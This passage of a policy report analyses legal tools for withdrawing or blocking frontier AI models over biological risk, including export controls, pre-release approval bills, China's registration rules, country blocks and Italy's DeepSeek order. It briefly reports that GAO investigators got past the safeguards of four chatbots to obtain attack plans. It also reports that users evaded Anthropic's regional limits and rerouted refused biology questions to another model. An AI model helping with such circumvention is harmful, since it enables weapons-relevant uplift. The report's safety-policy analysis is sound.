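An even more basic difficulty is that export law applies only to exports, and it is unclear whether a user who receives an answer from a hosted model has been sent anything the law controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

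| What the government controls | Who would need a licence | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive such answers | The letter did not specify any |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce has traditionally not treated remote use of software as an export |

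Lutnick's letter makes sense only on the broadest of these readings. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading "a considerable stretch". A transfer inside the United States counts as an export only if the company releases technology or source code to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or code. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, and that companies have relied on those opinions since.

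Commerce could reply that a hosted model does reveal something about itself, because a competitor can train another model to imitate it by asking it a very large number of questions. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on transfers inside the country expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of working out the source code doesn't make sharing the program a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make every conversation with a model one.

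In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology covered by export law. This also suggests that BIS may not already have that power, though legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that already exists. Rozenshtein considered the overall legal framework at least "facially plausible", though he wrote before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

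Harvard Law Review concludes that sanctions law would have been an even weaker basis for this order. Sanctions law covers transactions as well as exports, and the US Treasury already uses it to bar companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A related executive order on communications technology deals with imports and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it could not have acted in quite the same way.

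A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped its case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented it. An order that lasts only a few weeks can easily end before a court rules on it, even if it causes considerable losses.

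Commerce has since regulated remote access in a more conventional way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule regulates a physical product that export law clearly covers, so it does not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

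### How a biological order might differ

An order based on biological risk might be easier to justify legally. Export rules already control unpublished information on how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, including Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza virus and ricin. If a model gave a foreign user such information, Commerce could argue that the answer was an export, without having to show that every use of the model was an export. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, think that the developer could be responsible for such an export, and that this possibility should encourage companies to test their models more carefully.

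The Commerce Department also has a power better suited to biological threats. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that "is informed" letters can cover activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce could use that power without invoking foreign military intelligence.

These arguments would support a narrower order than the one issued in June 2026. The rules exempt published information, and much of what a chatbot says about biology restates published work, although Bloomfield and colleagues note that a model may combine public facts into something new that the rules do cover. A developer could also comply by blocking the controlled answers and leaving the rest of the model available. Commerce would have to show that these blocks were unreliable before it could justify shutting off all foreign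 users.

### What export controls do to biological testing

The same rules can make it harder to find out whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators try to get a model to produce the kind of information that export law controls, then discuss the results with colleagues. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. If an American tester in Washington sends controlled results to a British colleague in California, the law may treat the message as an export to the United Kingdom.

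A licence can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish their tests within weeks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the company can then delay the release, use only American testers and perhaps miss something, or risk breaking the law. OpenAI raised the problem with the White House in October 2025, listing export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

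The problem is smaller for testers from the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The Commerce Department's rules allow companies to share certain biological information with people from these countries without a licence, and most of the foreign experts that developers want to hire probably come from them. The State Department's stricter rules on military technology cover biological agents modified for military use, and their exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude information about such agents. A test on weaponised anthrax could therefore require a licence even for a British expert.

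American testers also face uncertainty about whether their work is legal. Export rules forbid US citizens, wherever they are, to provide any service that they know may help someone develop a biological weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that testing a model in good faith should not count as such a service, but the government has not confirmed this. Some researchers may avoid useful tests because they fear prosecution.

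The June order was a more direct obstacle because it restricted the model as well as information about its results. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, and Rozenshtein warned that export controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but under the order it would also have needed a licence to continue. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later.

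Bloomfield and colleagues propose official guidance that genuine biosecurity testing is lawful, guaranteed response times for licence requests, and a standing exemption for approved organisations. To qualify, an organisation would have to screen its staff, keep records for the government to inspect and work only with people from low-risk countries. The exemption would carry some risk, because test results can show attackers what a model could do for them. But without it, a government that withdrew a model for biological reasons could lose the help of the foreign experts best able to judge when the model was safe to return.

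## Laws and bills that require approval before release

The US order of June 2026 removed two models that customers were already using. Proposals for earlier control would instead require a developer to get permission, submit to tests or show that the risk is acceptable before release. No US law requires this yet. Congress has passed none of the federal bills, and the state laws mainly require disclosure. China requires public AI services to register before launch, but its tests mostly concern political and other unlawful content.

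### Three attempts to make release conditional

Two Senate bills and one New York bill would have made it unlawful to release a model in some circumstances. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The table describes the Senate bills as introduced and the New York bill as the legislature first passed it.

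| | 2024 Senate bill | 2025 Senate bill | RAISE, June 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or designed for biology or another listed field | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some models distilled from these |
| Biological trigger | "Insufficiently mitigated" biological risk to national security | None by name | Unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a biological weapon killing or seriously injuring 100 people |
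| Who decides | An under secretary of commerce | The developer, once it has joined a federal test programme | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Lapsed | Not passed | Release clause removed before the law took effect |

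Romney's bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. The office would design a test, and the developer would run it and send in the results with notice of the planned release. The under secretary would then have up to 90 days to review whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from giving dangerous help. If the under secretary refused approval, the developer would receive an explanation and could request a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary, either of which could take another 90 days.

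The bill prohibited the release of a model only after the under secretary had ruled against it. Because the developer did not need a positive decision, this was not quite a licence. The bill did not expressly require the developer to wait for a review to finish, though Commerce might have added a waiting period by regulation. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, the sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" to avoid unnecessary obstacles.

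The bill measured a model's danger against what a person could do without any model above the compute threshold. A developer therefore could not defend a new model by pointing out that a competitor's leading model already gave the same help. Smaller models counted towards this baseline, so it would have risen as they improved.

The bill also avoided the EU's difficulty with protein models, because a model designed for biology did not have to be general-purpose. Such a model still had to exceed 10^26 operations, however, and Evo 2 used about a fiftieth of that. The bill would have required the commerce secretary to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, and Congress would then have had to act on them. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct.

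Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The department would test each model and write a report, but the bill sets no score that a model must reach before release. A developer that cooperated could therefore release a model even if it did very well on a test of weapon-making. The bill does not mention biology, but the incidents it lists for study include "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the government, which could include a biological attack.

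The programme is mainly a way to collect evidence. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would already be a "de facto regulatory scheme", and notes that the bill provides no new money. Because the bill sets no deadline for testing and does not define when a developer has participated enough, a programme without enough money for staff might hold up every release, or let models through after a token check.

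The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if it lapses, its proposal may continue in a broader draft from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, which contains a part whose headings match Hawley's programme.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would leave most release decisions to developers but regulate how they make them. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and state the risk thresholds they use to decide whether to release a model. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need assessments from independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

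Those organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the closest any of the federal texts comes to defining acceptable risk, but it is an awkward standard for biology. Nobody can estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic with much confidence, and a developer could try to justify a risk to public health with a general-purpose model's unrelated benefits, such as time saved on accounting.

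The definition of the risk is more precise. It covers help with a biological weapon if that help is "not publicly available" and could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that people can find in a similar form from sources other than foundation models. The bill also excludes harm from a model working with other software if the model did not "materially contribute". That phrase could be disputed at length in the case of an agent that operates a protein design tool for a novice. The bill would not cover most design models, because it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for generality. Commerce could raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, but not lower it.

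The bill would also create an emergency power. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", so the secretary could argue that the danger exists as soon as people can use the model, even though a biological attacker may still need months of laboratory work.

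Anthropic has circulated a competing draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relying on a Politico report from October, describes similar limits of 50 people or $1 billion and lists a biological weapon as one of three sources of risk. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could do so. This would rule out an order like the one of June 2026, which a single official signed without a hearing.

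A judge would at least have to hear the company's case and explain the decision. But the judge would probably know little about virology, and the government might be unwilling to show its evidence in court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another outline on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would let the government block models that independent tests find unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

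In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a similar power, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). They also wanted the power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A duty of care would put much of the burden of proof on the developer without requiring officials to examine every model.

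According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, Senator Mark Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency their model's weights at least 21 days before release. Developers would be fined at least $100,000 for each day a model stayed available in breach of this duty. Three weeks might let the government prepare for a dangerous model, but preparing for a biological threat can take far longer than patching software.

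Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further and require a true licence. Under the framework described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter, and high-risk systems would need federal approval after tests in isolated government facilities. Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill, and it does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear whether a university laboratory that publishes a protein model would need a charter.

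### What became of New York's release clause

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It included no review office or official test. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order as well as a fine, so New York alone could have forced a model off the state's market. Courts often decide what is unreasonable in lawsuits over dangerous products, but they can usually learn from earlier accidents. Under this bill, a developer would have had to guess how a judge would assess the risk of a weapon that nobody had built.

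Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which New York completed in 2026, removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties falling on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They must also report serious incidents, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

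SB 53 gives no official the power to refuse a release, but it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If a company has promised in its framework not to release a model that could help novices build a known pathogen, releasing one would break the law. The company could avoid this by changing the promise first and publishing its reasons. A developer that never made such a promise could disclose a worrying test result and release the model anyway.

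Illinois's SB 315 will also require large developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). An auditor may be harder to mislead than the readers of a company report, but a yearly audit could come months after a dangerous model is released for sale. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

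Congress could still weaken these duties or make them national. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the states' requirements for frameworks. Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' plan would override some state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict than the Act. Under that version, a state could presumably try again to pass a release clause like New York's.

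### Registration in China

China has required a form of approval since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, almost any public chatbot meets that description.

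The provider first tests its training data and the model's answers, alone or with an outside assessor. It sends the results, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The office tries out the service and forwards the application to the national administration for a decision. An approved service gets a registration number, which it must display. Companies that build a product on a registered model can use a shorter provincial procedure. Penalties include warnings, orders to correct the problem and suspension of the service.

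A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, set out the criteria for the assessment. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The document listed 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of commercial ethics and inaccurate answers. Providers were also supposed to pay attention to the possible use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but this was not one of the 31 risks and had no test of its own.

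A model could therefore register in China without anyone having measured whether it helps people make a pathogen. Still, the numerical pass marks are more definite than anything in the US bills, and the administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. This suggests that a government can run approval on a large scale, at least when it only needs to read a model's answers, which takes much less work than measuring biological uplift.

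The rules apply to any service offered to the public in mainland China, wherever its provider is based. If a foreign service does not comply, the regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it. Under the 2024 document, companies that built on another developer's model also had to use a registered one, so a Chinese company could not offer an unregistered foreign model under its own name. These rules can keep a foreign model from the Chinese public even if nobody has found it dangerous. They do not cover organisations that use a model only internally, so a Chinese laboratory could run a downloaded foreign model for its own virology research without registering it.

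### Arguments over approval before release

Supporters of approval before release argue that some harm cannot be undone, because no authority can recall a contagious pathogen or instructions that a user has already saved. They contrast this with harm from a faulty product, for which a court can order compensation.

The argument for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, which no later order can fully withdraw, and weaker for hosted models whose developers watch closely for misuse. Opponents can argue that a biological attack takes months to prepare, which often leaves time to withdraw a hosted model after release, and the US government needed only hours to do so in June 2026. But withdrawal helps only if someone notices the danger, and a person planning an attack will try to hide it. Anyone who has already received the crucial help keeps it.

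The most obvious drawback of requiring approval is delay. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November, so two consecutive 90-day reviews would have taken longer than the time between those releases. Vaccine researchers would have had to wait along with everyone else. The 2024 bill tried to limit delay with its deadline and presumption of approval, but an understaffed office would end up approving models it had not examined. A 90-day deadline would also rule out a laboratory trial like the one in 2025.

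Another objection is that large companies would capture the system. They can afford testers and lawyers, they know more about their models than officials do, and they may welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. Anthropic's draft shows how early a company can influence the rules. The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator with few potential customers would still have a reason to please them.

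The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring evaluators to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. To protect small developers, the bill applies its framework and audit duties only to companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This spares start-ups and universities, but it also leaves out the developers of cheap biological design models. A rule that covered them would need a much simpler procedure or public funding for the tests.

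Critics can also argue that the tests are too weak to justify either approval or refusal. An unreliable test might exclude a harmless model or reassure the public about a dangerous one. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would address this by starting tests without a pass mark and having the department recommend standards based on the results, though dangerous models could reach the market in the meantime. Imprecise tests can also be used more narrowly, to reveal that a model's safeguards fail within a day, even though they may not show whether the model doubles a novice's chance of success.

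### The GAO tests and the new Congress

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, published the results of a test of this narrower kind. MeriTalk (2026) reports that investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring, randomly assigning two to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about the electrical grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) adds that all four refused at first. The investigators got past each model's safeguards in less than 12 hours and assembled plans that the GAO considered largely viable.

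None of the tests concerned biology, and they did not measure uplift, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the companies. Some developers also run separate filters for biological weapons, which a question about explosives may not trigger. Under a rule like the 2024 bill's, an official would have to decide whether safeguards were sufficient. The result is still relevant to that decision, because an official who had seen only the first refusals would have reached the wrong conclusion about all four.

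Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation and co-sponsored Romney's bill, responded that "Congress must quickly take up and pass legislation to address AI safety threats". She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She has promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of requiring testing before release.

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it is probably possible to find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which would take four Republicans if every Democrat voted in favour. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, or at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin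 expects that to be very hard unless legislators weaken the rules or public concern grows. He suggests starting with measures that both parties already support, and using bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

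## Blocking hosted models by country

When a government bars a hosted model, the developer is in the best position to block the country's residents, because it controls the accounts and can usually see where requests come from. Developers already block whole countries for their own reasons. Anthropic bars users in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, among others, and RTÉ quotes the company as citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks". A government that excluded a model would need the same kind of block, but the developer might not want to impose it.

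### Five cases of biological research

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which users who had got around these regional limits used Claude for biological research. The research had medical or scientific uses but could also have supported a weapons programme. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. All the figures come from Anthropic, which withholds the names of the users' countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

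| Research | What the safeguards stopped | How Anthropic found the account |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that affect its spread and its escape from immunity | Help with a grant application, but not later help with editing the results | A blocked request led to an investigation |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Use of the stronger models, but not weeks of work with two weak ones | Anthropic does not explain |
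| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Nothing: Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Anthropic does not explain, but notes that logins came through proxies shared with a group of banned accounts |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to design new variants | Very little | Anthropic does not explain |
| Redesign of several toxins by computer | Very little | Anthropic does not explain |

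In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, but the company investigated further because the application placed the work at a military research institute. It found an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator was back within days. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Excluding one model from a country could similarly lead users to switch to another, and the benefit would then depend on how much weaker the next available model was.

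The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave limited, mostly clerical help. If that is right, the biology safeguards reduced the risk after the country block had failed.

The classifiers did little in the other three cases because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. These users were experts, and their stated aims were often medical. The venom researcher, for example, was looking for painkillers and antidepressants. The smallpox-related project aimed to find genes whose removal would weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen those genes' effects. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in work like this.

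Anthropic said it banned the venom and toxin researchers because of their location. A country rule can therefore be useful even when people get around it, because the developer can close an account without first proving the research was dangerous. The rule also blocks a lot of harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

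Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they do not show how common such use is or how much of it the company misses. The company takes them as evidence that researchers connected to hostile states routinely get past its controls, but not that Claude is about to enable a biological attack. It argues for offering advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users. Anthropic sells that kind of access, so its argument calls for some caution, though the first case supports it fairly strongly.

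### The layers of a country block

Developers combine several checks, each of which blocks some legitimate users. The simplest is based on where a connection comes from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers that they may be unable to log in while travelling, and that errors can continue after they return home. Determined users can evade location checks, so developers do not rely on them alone.

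App stores add a second layer of blocking, since the Claude app may not appear in the store in an unsupported region, according to Anthropic's help pages. Honest users who have moved to a supported country may also be unable to find the app if their store account is still registered in the old one, but they lose little if they can reach the website.

Phone checks exclude more people. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* requires every new user to receive a text message on a number from a supported country. Landlines and internet-based numbers do not qualify. Someone who arrives with a number from an unsupported country must get a new one first. Each number can verify only three accounts, so four family members who share a phone cannot each have one.

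Payment checks don't affect people who use a free version. Anthropic's *Why was my card declined?* (2026) tells customers to check that their billing address and their card's country of origin are both eligible. OpenAI also requires a card from a bank in a supported region. A student from an unsupported country who is studying abroad but still banks at home may therefore be unable to subscribe.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled from places such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A German laboratory 51% owned by a Chinese parent would lose access, even if all its staff were German and worked on vaccines. If the parent held 49%, the laboratory would pass the 50% test, but Anthropic might still decide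 that the parent controlled it.

Asking for identity documents is the most intrusive check, and Anthropic does it only in certain situations, such as when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the physical document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their registration number. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital identity cards or temporary paper IDs, which could exclude someone waiting for a replacement passport. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worry about how their data will be stored and used. A passport shows a person's nationality rather than their location, so a developer cannot tell from it alone whether someone is in an excluded country.

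Cloud providers have to apply the block too, because they sell Claude to their own customers. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as providers. Errors in Amazon's checks can be hard for a customer to correct. In *Amazon Bedrock models access revoked all of a sudden*, an unverified forum post, a user in Serbia reports losing access to Claude without notice. Amazon's support staff reportedly blamed a Russian tax address, but the user denied ever having one.

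Selling through a cloud provider can also make misuse harder to notice. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock* recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of records to investigate possible misuse, but the logging service gives neither Amazon nor Anthropic access to the content. A regulator would therefore need to find out which company monitors each route to the model and what it can see.

### Relying on the company that has lost its market

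In the five cases, Anthropic investigated the accounts, judged the research and imposed the bans. Governments can help, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public information among the sources of the company's leads. But a government normally cannot see what people ask a hosted model, and it cannot close their accounts.

An exclusion therefore depends heavily on the cooperation of the excluded company. Anthropic has strong reasons to enforce its own regional limits, since it regards some of the governments in those regions as adversaries and competitors there copy its models. A developer that had lost a market over a disputed biological test would have much less reason to look for remaining users, because it would have to pay investigators to find paying customers and then turn them away. It might only block connections from the country.

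The regulator could make this harder by specifying the checks in its order and requiring regular reports on the accounts closed. Its officials could also try to open accounts from inside the country, an inexpensive way to test whether the company was enforcing the block. But the order would need a realistic standard. If it prohibited all use, a company could violate it simply because a banned operator returned under a new identity, as happened in the chikungunya case. A duty to take reasonable steps would be fairer, though the company and the regulator could then disagree about which steps were reasonable.

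Even a developer willing to block users by country can struggle with the volume of unauthorised use. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of distilling Claude. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

This matters for biology because Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little biology. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. A country that blocked Claude could later face a copy with some of the same abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling its models, but the concern does not depend on its accusations against any one company.

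People may also use an excluded model without knowing it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If this account is accurate, a regulator could remove every product called Claude and still leave Claude's answers on the market under another name. To detect this, the regulator would have to examine how other companies' services work.

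### Orders to other companies

A state has little direct power over a developer with no office, staff or assets in its territory. It has more power over the app stores, cloud providers, payment firms and internet providers that connect the developer with local users, because these companies usually do business in the country, but it needs a law that allows it to give them orders. The main precedents concern gambling, social media and unregistered chatbots, so they show how such orders work but not when a biological risk would justify them.

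The 2024 US law on TikTok shows how much pressure a state can put on app stores. It prohibits them from distributing or updating a covered app and sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 for each US user who gains access as a result, or $50 billion for ten million users. Apple and Google removed TikTok in January 2025 and restored it the next month, after the government assured them that it would not enforce the penalties. China has used its influence over app stores against AI products. Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the country's registration rules took effect.

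Removing an app from an app store prevents new downloads and updates, but installed copies may keep working and people can often use the website instead. A government without a law specifically for blocking AI models may be able to use another law, as Italy used data protection law against the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Cloud providers can withdraw individual models. After the US order of June 2026, Amazon withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from its customers but left other Claude models running. The notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) dates from about four hours after the commerce secretary's letter. The episode shows that a cloud provider can act quickly, but because Amazon acted at Anthropic's request, it does not show what a government could force a provider to do against the developer's wishes.

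A government would have its best chance of blocking a hosted model if the provider ran it in a local data centre. Anthropic offers local hosting in Europe, Canada and parts of Asia because many customers want their data to stay in the region. A provider with equipment in the country has a lot to lose, and the authorities could order it to stop serving the model there. Users might still reach the model on servers in another country.

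Payment firms can cut off a developer's income from the country. Under rules based on a 2006 US law, banks and card networks must have procedures to identify and block payments to illegal gambling sites, many of which operate from abroad. A similar rule for AI would not affect free use. A subscription also often covers several models, so blocking payments for a dangerous one might cut researchers off from a harmless one.

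Internet providers can block the developer's website, usually just as imprecisely. India blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020 under its Information Technology Act. Under the EU's market surveillance regulation, if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, authorities can require online service providers to restrict access to the site that offers it. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems such as chatbots, so authorities could use it against a developer that ignored the Commission, even though the Commission's powers over models do not include blocking orders. But a website block might not stop a local company's software from reaching the model through a server abroad.

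A government can also forbid local organisations to use the model. Hospitals, universities and drug companies would mostly obey, because they have licences and reputations to protect. They are also the users most likely to use the model's biological abilities to develop treatments. Someone planning an attack would have less reason to obey, and if the developer had stopped cooperating, the government might be unable to find out what that person was asking the model.

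## Open-weight models and the limits of a national ban

A government can block a hosted model by putting pressure on a company that users rely on to reach it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without any such company. Italy's 2025 action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek illustrates the difference. It concerned personal data rather than biology, but it is a well-documented attempt to block a service whose models were also free to download.

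### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot handled personal data. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also said that EU data protection law did not apply to it. In its order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the authority rejected this because people in Italy could use the service. It found that DeepSeek kept their data in China without the required safeguards, published its privacy policy only in English and had no representative in the EU. It ordered the company to immediately stop processing the data of anyone in Italy, and warned of fines and criminal penalties.

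A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a ban on serving Italy. But it changed little, because the app was already gone from the app stores and the website kept working. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that the authority wrote to an association of internet providers but could not demand a block. Italian law requires providers to block illegal betting and pirated football, but it gave the authority no such power in privacy cases. The authority told Longo's newspaper that if it could not block an illegal service, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures". Help Consumatori's *Deepfake, Garante Privacy chiede il blocco rapido delle piattaforme* reports that in May 2026 the authority was still asking for the power to cut connections from Italy, this time because of services that make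 sexual deepfakes.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority settled a case with DeepSeek over whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false (AGCM, 2025). Another Italian authority had told DeepSeek to stop serving Italians almost eleven months earlier, but the chatbot still replied in Italian when officials tested it that December. Under the settlement, DeepSeek promised to add warnings in Italian and to show Italian terms of use whenever it detected an Italian internet address. It could presumably block those addresses too.

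South Korea had more success, at least for a while. According to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), South Korea's data protection authority announced in February 2025 that new downloads of the app had stopped, after DeepSeek admitted neglecting some Korean privacy rules. The service returned at the end of April. The main difference may have been that DeepSeek accepted South Korea's rules but disputed Italy's.

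Neither country's measure affected the models themselves. Xataka On's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek* pointed out at the time that people could run DeepSeek's models on their own computers without an internet connection. This sends no data to China, so it avoids the Italian authority's main complaint. For biological risk, however, the downloaded copy is the greater concern because it runs without supervision, whereas the developer of a hosted service can refuse a request or close an account. A government that followed Italy's approach in a biological case would therefore restrict the hosted service, which is the safer of the two channels.

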